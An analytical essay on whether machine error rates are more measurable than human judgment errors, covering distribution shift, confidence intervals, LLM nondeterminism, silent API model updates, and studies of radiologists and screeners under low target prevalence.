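# Are machine errors really more measurable than human judgment errors under distribution shift?

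## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Deference to AI means acting on a machine's answer without checking it case by case. One argument for it is that an evaluator can work out how often a machine is wrong but cannot do the same for a doctor, a judge or a driver, so the machine is safer to rely on. The comparison is much older than present-day AI. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl was already arguing for predicting patients' behavior from statistical tables instead of clinicians' impressions. The question here is whether machine error is better known than human error, and whether it stays known once the machine is used outside the setting where it was tested. This is narrower than the question of which predicts better.

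Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An evaluator can measure a machine's errors better than a person's.
2. The measured rate still describes the machine when conditions change.
3. A judge, human or machine, with a known error rate is safer to rely on than one whose error rate is unknown.

Therefore people should defer to the machine.

The conclusion is unsupported if any premise is false. For example, even a careful count of a program's errors on one hospital's patients does not establish its error rate at another hospital.

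Versions of this reasoning turn up in several fields, usually mixed with the simpler claim that machines make fewer mistakes. *Robophobia*, a law review article by Woods, argues that people hold machines to unreasonable standards on the roads, in hospitals and in courts. Its evidence on driving compares crash rates. Tesla reports one crash or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous system switched on, against a national figure of one crash every 492,000 miles. The two figures describe different driving, however exact they look. Tesla's covers only miles on which a driver chose to use the system and stayed behind the wheel, so the sevenfold gap can't be credited to the software alone. On courts, *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), an essay on the Blog of the APA, reports that an algorithm given the same information as bail judges could cut crime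 by up to 24.7 percent without changing the detention rate.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses the track-record argument for deferring to a machine's advice: if an authority reliably outperforms you, you do best to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing yours back in will tend to lower your accuracy. Lange rejects full replacement and argues that users should treat the machine's output as one reason among others. They should defer by default, but hold back when, among other things, the question lies outside the system's "validated domain". A forum post on AI safety, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how*, proposes a way to establish a track record. Developers would hold back data from after 2020, test whether AI agents make superhuman forecasts about it, and defer if the agents reach better conclusions than people would. Those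 forecasts can be checked against known outcomes, but research that nobody yet knows how to do can't be, so Lange's reason for holding back applies most strongly where the proposal would rely on the machine most. The stakes there are large. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" to mean a handover in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing safe successors and also make the strategic decisions.

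Most of these authors are talking about accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the legal version the "Awful Human Argument" (human decisions are often awful, and machines can do better) and think it far too optimistic about decisions that concern people. But "more accurate" and "more measurable" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. A program that marks every chest X-ray as normal is useless, but its error rate is the share of X-rays that are abnormal, which a hospital may know very well. A dermatologist may be almost never wrong in calling a mole harmless, but nobody knows how accurate those calls are, because hardly anyone checks the moles the dermatologist cleared. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out that patients go for biopsy only when the examination raises suspicion.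 Someone could therefore admit that a machine errs more often than a person and still prefer it, because a hospital can plan around errors it knows about. An accuracy study does not settle that argument, which depends on how well the errors can be measured.

### How errors are counted

An error rate is the share of cases in a stated population on which a judge gives the wrong answer, so it depends as much on the population as on what counts as wrong. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial X-ray reader, at its factory setting, on films from 940 adults in three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian one. Of these films, 197 were positive for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The software flagged 166 of them and missed 31 (false negatives). It also flagged 99 films that had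 no effusion (false positives). In total, it gave 130 wrong answers in 940, an error rate of about 14 percent.

But a single error rate can mislead. Only 21 patients had a visible pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. The software found 19, missed two and raised 21 false alarms, for a total of 23 errors and an error rate of 2.4 percent. Answering "no pneumothorax" for every patient would have produced only 21 errors, a slightly lower rate, while missing every case. Medical studies therefore report both sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the reader catches, and specificity, the share of negative cases that the reader correctly clears.

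Any such figure comes from a sample, so it carries a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate given that sample. By convention, evaluators use a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Basar and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 84 percent for effusion, with an interval from 79 to 89, based on 197 cases. For pneumothorax they had only 21 cases and estimated 90 percent, with a wider interval from 71 to 97. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so if the sample came from the wrong population, even a narrow interval can miss the true rate for the patients of interest.

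Counting errors also requires ground truth, the answer that evaluators treat as correct. A label is the recorded ground truth for one case. In the four-hospital study, radiologists took the labels from CT scans, which show far more than X-rays do. They counted an abnormality only if they also judged it visible on the X-ray, and they excluded lung nodules under 6 millimeters. If they had counted everything on the CT scans, the same software outputs would have included many more misses. The radiologists set the labels by consensus, with no independent second reading, so Basar and colleagues could not measure how often another team would have labeled the films differently. They accept that some apparent machine errors may be errors in the labels. A machine's error rate is its rate of disagreement with labels, which here, as very often, depend on human judgment.

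Developers normally estimate the rate on a test set, a group of labeled cases that they keep from the program during training and use only at the end. Castro and colleagues warn that reusing the same test set during development produces unrealistic scores.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a well-calibrated reader claims 80 percent confidence on each of a hundred films, about eighty of those answers should be right. Calibration is separate from the error rate, since a reader can be right 90 percent of the time while claiming to be certain every time. The four-hospital study had only the software's yes-or-no outputs, so it yielded error rates but no information about calibration. It also included no human readers, so the software's error rate was well measured but there was no human error rate to compare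 it with.

### Three meanings of "measurable"

Calling an error rate measurable may mean only that an evaluator can estimate it precisely on a given set of cases. Machines do well by this standard, but the evaluator must still choose what the number covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed list of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because the questions on the list are only a sample of that universe. Among the 22 language models that NIST examined, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test,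 and users may later ask different ones.

A stronger meaning is that the error rate in actual use is known, that is, how often the judge is wrong on the cases it is handling now. The argument for deference depends on this meaning, since a hospital that defers will live with the errors made on its own patients. Its supporters can usually offer only a test-set result. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, describes the gap in the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), noting that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point about pre-release tests in general. Even the four-hospital X-ray study, which tested a real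 product on real patients, doesn't establish a rate in use. Everyone in it had needed a CT scan, which probably made them sicker than most people who get a chest X-ray, and the researchers warn against applying the predictive values to ordinary patients.

"Measurable" can also mean that an evaluator can quickly measure the error rate again after something changes. Machines seem to have their greatest advantage here, because a program can readily read a thousand new X-rays. But new X-rays arrive without correct answers, so evaluators must wait for labels before they can count the program's errors. Engineers therefore build monitors that raise an alarm when the incoming data starts to look different, though such an alarm is a poor substitute for an error count. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two public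 chest X-ray classifiers without changing any of their outputs. A monitor on the representations still raised the alarm in all six trials.

Monitors can also miss a change in the data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that inspects cases one at a time, using images of handwritten digits. The detector flagged 80 percent of fives when the classifier had never seen one, but only 4 percent when the original data included fives and the new data contained nothing else, because no single five looked odd. Tests that compared whole batches of data did much better, but they too detect a change without measuring the new error rate. Rao and colleagues, who gathered the views of about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff, found that practitioners still lack trusted guidelines for monitoring AI systems in use.

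### What can change between the test and the use

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases on which a judge was tested and the cases it meets in use. Three kinds matter for an error rate. Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays did well in tests at a large city hospital, and a second hospital now installs it.

The second hospital may treat older and frailer people. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the right answer for a given case does not, so an X-ray that shows pneumonia at one hospital also shows it at the other. Castro and colleagues, who call this population shift, regard it as the mildest kind because a sound rule for reading an image stays sound, provided that the training data covered such patients. The average error rate can still change. If the program has always done worse on the elderly, it will make more errors where more patients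 are elderly, even though the program has not changed. Koch and colleagues use this example and conclude that such a change at least invalidates the original performance claim. A new type of scanner, which Castro and colleagues list separately, has a similar effect because the images change while the patients' diagnoses do not.

Prevalence shift is a change in the share of positive cases when positive and negative cases look as they did before. Prevalence can differ widely between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used data from three American hospital systems, where the share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent in one and 1.2 and 1.0 percent in the others. When a disease is rare, even a small false alarm rate among healthy patients can produce more false alarms than correct detections,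 so a flag from the same program is less likely to be correct. Across the four hospitals in the study by Basar and colleagues, pleural effusion ranged from 4.3 to 32.9 percent of patients, and the share of the software's effusion flags that were correct ranged from 14 to 89 percent. Prevalence shift alone can't fully explain these results, because it would have left sensitivity unchanged, and sensitivity varied from 69 to 91 percent.

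Concept shift, a change in the relation between what a case looks like and its right answer, is the hardest to deal with. The second hospital might want a report on every visible nodule, including the ones under 6 millimeters that the first hospital ignored. The same output on the same film would then go from correct to wrong. The relation can also change when the reporting rules stay the same. After a new virus arrives, a hazy patch that used to mean bacterial pneumonia may mean something else. Castro and colleagues, whose version of concept shift is a change in how annotators assign labels, see no clear remedy except relabeling cases. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that existing bounds on error can't be estimated from data once the new site has kinds of cases that the old one lacked, and they propose a bound that avoids the problem.

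Like software, a radiologist who changes hospitals can face older patients, a different rate of disease and unfamiliar reporting rules, and may or may not adjust. These changes tend to occur together for both. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes models that did worse outside their home institution, Duke University. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 in the Duke test data, 27 of 103 in a younger group of patients at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a third, older group.

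## Why machine errors are easier to count

The first premise, that an evaluator can measure a machine's errors better than a person's, is the strongest part of the argument for deference. Because a trained program is a file, an evaluator can copy it, run the copy on a hundred thousand stored X-rays, log every input and output, and rerun it on any film that gave an odd result. Repeat tests are harder with a radiologist, who can't be copied and may remember a film from earlier the same afternoon.

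Evaluators can also test a program without labels by changing one detail of a case and running it again. Suppose a lender gives a program pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If sex should make no difference, both applications in a pair have the same right answer. When the program approves one and rejects the other, one of the decisions must be wrong, even if the lender can't tell which. If this happens in 10 percent of the pairs, the program is wrong on at least 5 percent of the applications. It may be wrong on many more, because the test can't detect pairs in which both decisions are wrong.

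### Specificity and the detection of discrimination

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues build a legal argument on these abilities. American discrimination cases often depend on why an employer chose one applicant over another, and a human employer may lie about the reason or not know it. People who build a hiring algorithm have to specify the outcome it predicts, the past cases it learns from, and the facts about each applicant that it may use. For example, a police department that wants "good officers" must decide whether that means making many arrests or getting on well with the community, and the ranking of applicants depends on the answer.

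An investigator who finds that the program turns down more women can then examine these choices one at a time. They can retrain the program on the same data to see whether the firm trained it badly or dishonestly, and can check whether a high school diploma would have changed the result for a particular applicant. None of this requires reading the code. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that nobody can tell what such a program will do without running it.

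Their claim depends on the law making firms store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and open it all to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their framework also covers only programs and data that are "fixed, stored objects". It excludes systems that retrain constantly, such as online ad placement, where the version that made a given decision may no longer exist.

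Auditors can study people's decisions too. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of "unjustified" disparities that applies to both. It would flag hiring decisions that favor members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent. An auditor could apply it to a manager's past hires, but can't have the manager make last year's decision again with one line of the résumé changed and no memory of the original.

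Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, describe human decision-making as algorithmic too. These "human algorithms" run in brains, legislatures, agencies and courts. They are prone to fatigue, poor memory, prejudice and groupthink, and outsiders can see little of how they work. Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case whether to automate, based on whether a digital algorithm would demonstrably improve on the status quo. Officials can demonstrate an improvement only if they measure the human process too, so having error counts only for the machine isn't a reason to prefer it.

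### What a larger sample buys

Speed matters because measuring an error rate precisely takes many cases. If an evaluator measures an error rate *p* on *n* independent cases, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At an error rate of 5 percent, 200 cases give a margin of about 3 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. With 20,000 cases, the margin falls to 0.3 points. Because of the square root, a margin one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many cases. A doctor reading 100 test films a day would need 200 working days to read 20,000.

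Comparing two judges takes even more cases. Suppose each judge reads a different set of cases, and one errs on 5 percent and the other on 4 percent. An evaluator needs about 6,700 cases from each judge to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Large samples help most when errors are rare. If a program's true error rate were 0.1 percent, its chance of getting 3,000 cases right in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. An evaluator who sees no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* cases puts the upper limit at 3/*n*. A perfect score on 100 cases only rules out error rates above about 3 percent, which is not enough assurance when an error could kill someone.

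This arithmetic assumes correct labels and cases drawn at random from the population of interest. Running a program a hundred times on the same 200 films shows how much its answers vary on those films but adds no information about other patients, so the sample is still 200 cases. Labeling also limits how many cases can be tested, however fast the program is. The radiologists in the four-hospital X-ray study would have had to do the same labeling to test a human reader. The machine's advantage is greatest where labels arrive without extra work, as when a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid.

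### Human inconsistency

Human experts disagree with one another, and with themselves on different days. Solove and Matsumi quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, who calls this noise, or "unwanted variability in judgments". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues popularized the noise audit as a way to measure it. An organization gives the same cases to many of its experts, or gives them twice to one expert without mentioning the repetition, and compares the answers.

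Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a parody that treats people as a risky new technology, reports two measurements of inconsistency in human judgment. Programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71 percent. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, where identical ratings would give 1. If each rating is a stable opinion plus random noise, then noise accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in the ratings.

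Like the loan test, a noise audit needs no labels. If two radiologists give different yes-or-no answers on 20 percent of films, one of them is wrong on each of those films, so their average error rate is at least 10 percent. But a noise audit can't show that experts rarely err, because two people who trained at the same hospital can make the same mistake.

These audits also show that human inconsistency is measurable, at least under test conditions. In practice, it is hard to give one person enough repeated cases without the person recognizing them, although some employers do slip test cases into ordinary work. According to the essay in Behavioral Scientist, algorithms give the same decision every time, provided that people measure and code the inputs correctly. That is true of a fixed formula, or of an X-ray classifier that a hospital keeps unchanged on its own computers, but much less true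 of language models, which now do much of the work that people might hand over to machines.

### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should get the same answer each time.

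A language model often gives different answers to the same question. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight sets of questions at temperature zero. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between identical runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of them. It got 88 of the questions right at least once but only 44 right every time.

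Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause of nondeterminism to the way companies run these models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and every later token may then differ.

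*GYROval* (2026) recounts that a laboratory ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and got 80 different completions. After the laboratory rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 were identical. Making results repeatable slows the software down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown at about 34 percent, down from 61.5 percent in the original version. Commercial services don't generally offer repeatability. According to Anthropic's documentation, results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero.

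A model's error rate can be stable even when its individual answers vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task and got a success rate close to 96 percent each time, although individual outputs differed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences matter mainly when a model gives a token a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. It concludes that gaps between models' benchmark scores are more likely to come from differences between the models than from this kind of noise. An evaluator can account for the variation by running each case several times and reporting the spread.

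The problem is worse for agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

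Two agents with the same accuracy can score very differently on this scale. An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks every time and never solves the rest has an average consistency of 1. One that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of only 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. They also had to discard 24 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in one of their two benchmarks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong labels. Accuracy was considerably higher on the remaining tasks, so some of the errors that evaluators had counted against the agents were errors in the benchmark.

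Run-to-run variation is a bigger problem for altered-input tests. If a program approves a loan application but rejects it after the lender changes the applicant's sex, the cause may be the change or random variation. The lender has to run both versions many times to find out which. The lower bound still holds, since one of the two decisions must be wrong.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to deal with variation between runs. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that it may only move the variation from between runs to between questions. At a normal temperature, a model with a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly averages about 0.7 points on it over many runs. At zero, it tends to score either 0 or 1, and repeating the question doesn't help. In a true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4.

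### Different wordings of the same question

Wording causes more variation than batch size. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompts with the same meaning and different formats. For Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, and the worst scored 9 percent. An evaluator who tried only one of those prompts could have reported a score anywhere in that range.

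Some newer models vary far less than those older ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no added instructions, an instruction to act as an expert, and a fixed answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. But a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, and the questions stayed the same throughout.

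Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task five times the way a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. The drop in performance varied a good deal between models, and the newest did only modestly better. Surprisingly, these rewrites could hurt performance more than the random tool failures the researchers introduced, which most of the agents handled well.

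The error rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A hospital that sends every film to a model with the same instructions can test that combination and rely on the result. A company whose customers write their own prompts needs to test the model on a sample of those prompts, and a new group of customers may write different ones. This weakens the claim that an evaluator is measuring one fixed thing, but measurement is still possible, since testing five wordings of every task is much easier with a model than with a person.

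### Unannounced changes of version

Changes to the model itself are more troublesome because the user may not know about them. Most people reach a commercial model through an API, a connection that sends their request to the company's servers, and the company can change what runs there. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to a model and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. The probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps.

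The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The overall rate was a little under one change per endpoint per year. All but three changes involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. Asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

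The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and a change it flags may not have affected the error rate. But it does let an outsider detect changes cheaply. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question algebra test every hour. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, supplied the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works without them and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

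An update can change a model's error rate substantially. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts a 2023 case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months. The two versions were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so a careful user could have known to recheck the old figure. Users of Grok, the model on the social network X, had no such notice on three occasions in 2025 when altered standing instructions went live. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

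Customers can only partly protect themselves from unannounced model changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, and five documented a way to stay on a particular version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one in the company's safety report. A general name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 for several successive models. Six of the nine companies also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, which may discourage independent tests.

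This is close to the opposite of the condition that Kleinberg and colleagues set. A developer, or a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, does have the fixed, stored object they describe, so the first premise holds for them. A customer who buys answers over the internet measures whatever the company was serving on the day of the test. The customer can repeat the test often, which most patients can't do with their doctors, but has to know that there is a reason to repeat it.

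### Decisions without a correct answer

Everything so far assumes there is a right answer to compare decisions with. Solove and Matsumi object that many decisions about people have none. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but no fact settles whether the right sentence is four years or six. That depends on what punishment is for and how to weigh fairness to one person against the interests of everyone else. Predictions of reoffending have a different problem, because the sentence itself affects whether the person reoffends. They also argue that people and machines reach these decisions in such different ways that the two can't be meaningfully compared.

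They also question the value of consistency. A biased judge sees a limited number of defendants and is probably not biased in the same way every day, whereas a biased program applies its bias to everyone. Inconsistent decisions may also reflect real disagreement in society about what is right. On this view, inconsistency is partly a virtue, but a noise audit of sentencing would count it as a defect.

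Woods replies that the crucial question is whether an algorithm, whatever its flaws, outperforms the methods already in use, and Coglianese and Lai agree. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects an algorithm for being imperfect. It doesn't fully answer Solove and Matsumi, because comparing performance requires a standard, and they object that there isn't one. But where there is no standard, human error is as undefined as machine error, so neither can be shown to have the lower rate.

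The objection to consistency is weaker. If two defendants with the same record and offense get different sentences because one judge slept badly, the difference doesn't reflect anyone's values. An evaluator can measure that kind of variation without knowing the correct sentence. The point about scale is sound, since a program's bias can reach far more people than one judge's. But a bias that appears in every case is also the easiest kind to detect, provided someone has permission to test the program.

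## How human errors are measured, and how they move

Researchers can measure how often experts such as doctors and fingerprint examiners are wrong by waiting for the outcomes of real decisions, slipping cases with known answers into the experts' ordinary work, or giving them a test made up of such cases. These methods bear on the first premise of the argument for deference, which requires human error to be hard to measure as well as programs to be easy to test. Bolder versions of the argument hold that nobody can know how often these experts are wrong.

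### Following up real outcomes

In breast screening, a radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and either recalls the woman for more tests or clears her. The screening service stores the decision and later matches it against a cancer registry. A cancer diagnosed within a set period after an all-clear, such as a year, counts as a miss. A recall that leads to no cancer diagnosis counts as a false positive.

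Follow-up can produce very large samples. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, sorted 2,937,312 Norwegian screen readings from 2012 to 2018 into true and false positives and negatives. By comparison, the four-hospital test of X-ray software had 940 patients. Follow-up can also show a human error rate changing. *Screening mammography sensitivity is improving, study shows* (2010) reports on 2.5 million American mammograms in six registries. Sensitivity rose from 71.4 percent in 1996 to 83.8 percent in 2004, while specificity fell from 93.6 to 91.7 percent.

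But those results appeared six years after the last mammogram. The method also misses slow-growing cancers that surface after the follow-up period ends, and it gives much weaker evidence about individuals than about a whole service. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) describes a study of 123 radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms of women with symptoms. Their sensitivity ranged from 27 to 100 percent. Each radiologist read only about 290 mammograms on average, and most of the women presumably had no cancer, so some of the range must be due to chance.

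### Planting known cases in ordinary work

An evaluator can avoid the wait for answers by taking cases whose answers are already known, disguising them as new ones and mixing them into the day's work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this at the breast-screening service of a large academic hospital. Fourteen radiologists agreed to take part without knowing which cases would be planted.

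Birdwell, the radiologist on the team, chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. The women without cancer had shown no sign of it for at least two more years. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers. Some of those films were taken a year or two before the diagnosis, and a radiologist had read them as normal, missing a tumor that was visible in hindsight. The team gave each case an invented name and patient number and added the cases to the queue over nine months, with one reader per case. Readers learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none said they had recognized one. About 0.3 percent of the women in the screening program had cancer, and the planted cases raised that to only about 1 percent.

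Nine months after the planting ended, six of the fourteen readers went through all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. This time, half the films showed cancer, and the readers knew they were in a study.

The radiologists had missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary work, but they missed 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The false positive rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27 percent compared with 20 percent in the clinic, though that difference could be chance.

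With only 50 cancers, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 30 percent figure runs from about 19 to 44 percent. The figure also isn't the hospital's own miss rate, because Birdwell picked the cancers to cover a range of types and difficulty. The comparison between the two settings is sounder because the films were identical, but the settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues saw no way to avoid this, because clinic staff would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and no radiologist could read the thousands of normal films needed to make cancer rare in a laboratory. They doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should try harder when the patients seem real.

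Airports routinely plant test cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. This lets the airport measure performance and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Some fingerprint laboratories also run blind tests. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center based at Iowa State University, describes a test in which the database search put the correct finger among its top ten candidates 41.7 percent of the time, compared with the 53.4 percent expected from the quality of the prints. An examiner can't match a print that the software doesn't return, so a planted case can test the person and the machine together.

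### The prevalence effect

The gap between 12 and 30 percent fits an earlier laboratory finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and other colleagues had asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who check cervical smears.

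Psychologists explain this by assuming that each film arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader, usually more if there is cancer. The reader recalls the woman if the suspicion passes a threshold. Readers who rarely see a cancer come to set a higher threshold, so they miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, even if they are as good as ever at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Wolfe's group found the reverse when nearly every picture contained a target.

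A higher threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the breast-screening study. The usual version of the model assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for cancers and one for healthy women. Under that assumption, a threshold high enough to cut false positives from 27 to 20 percent would have raised misses from 12 to only about 17 percent. Chance may explain part of the difference, given the small sample, but lapses of attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared on 10 or 50 percent of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare ones to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also suggests that people who almost always answer "nothing there" may, out of habit, give that answer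 too quickly.

Detection gets much worse for extremely rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) used records from a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden object. Over about 200 million trials, players found 92 percent of the objects that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science). The relationship was close to logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. The players were not professionals and nothing depended on their answers, but some signs of breast cancer are just as rare. Architectural distortion, for example, appears in fewer than 0.05 percent of mammograms.

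Prevalence shift causes this failure in people, but not in a program with a fixed threshold. If the cancers look the same, the program catches the same share of them whether they appear in half the films or one in 300. This clearly favors the machine on the second premise, that a measured rate still holds when conditions change. But evaluators know about the human failure because they measured it, and they can predict its direction.

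Whether it makes people less accurate depends on which errors matter. Among 10,000 women with a cancer rate of 0.3 percent, 30 have cancer. Radiologists who behaved as they did with the planted cases would miss 9 of them and wrongly recall about 1,990 healthy women. If they behaved as they did in the laboratory, they would miss about 4 and wrongly recall about 2,690. The clinic's error rate is lower overall, and more than twice as many women go home with an undetected cancer. (The numbers of false recalls are too high for a real service, since the American registries recorded a recall rate of only 8.6 percent in 2004. The planted normal films were probably harder than most.)

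Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports some success with planted targets and feedback. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases worked no better than having a second person read every film.

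### Performance in the clinic and in the laboratory

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008), an earlier mammography study, seems to contradict Evans and colleagues. Nine experienced radiologists read two sets of films in a laboratory, one that they had already read in the clinic and one that none of them had read there. Both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening does. On average, the radiologists' original clinical decisions were significantly better than their laboratory ones (P = .035, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3.5 percent of the time). The radiologists had also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01).

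The studies conflict partly because they counted different things. Gur and colleagues considered sensitivity and specificity together. A radiologist who sets a higher threshold in the clinic will miss more cancers but recall fewer healthy women, and can perform better overall. An earlier laboratory experiment by Gur's group supports this. Changing the share of cancers had no effect on how well readers ranked cancers above normal films, but a reanalysis found that their confidence ratings shifted, as expected if their thresholds had changed.

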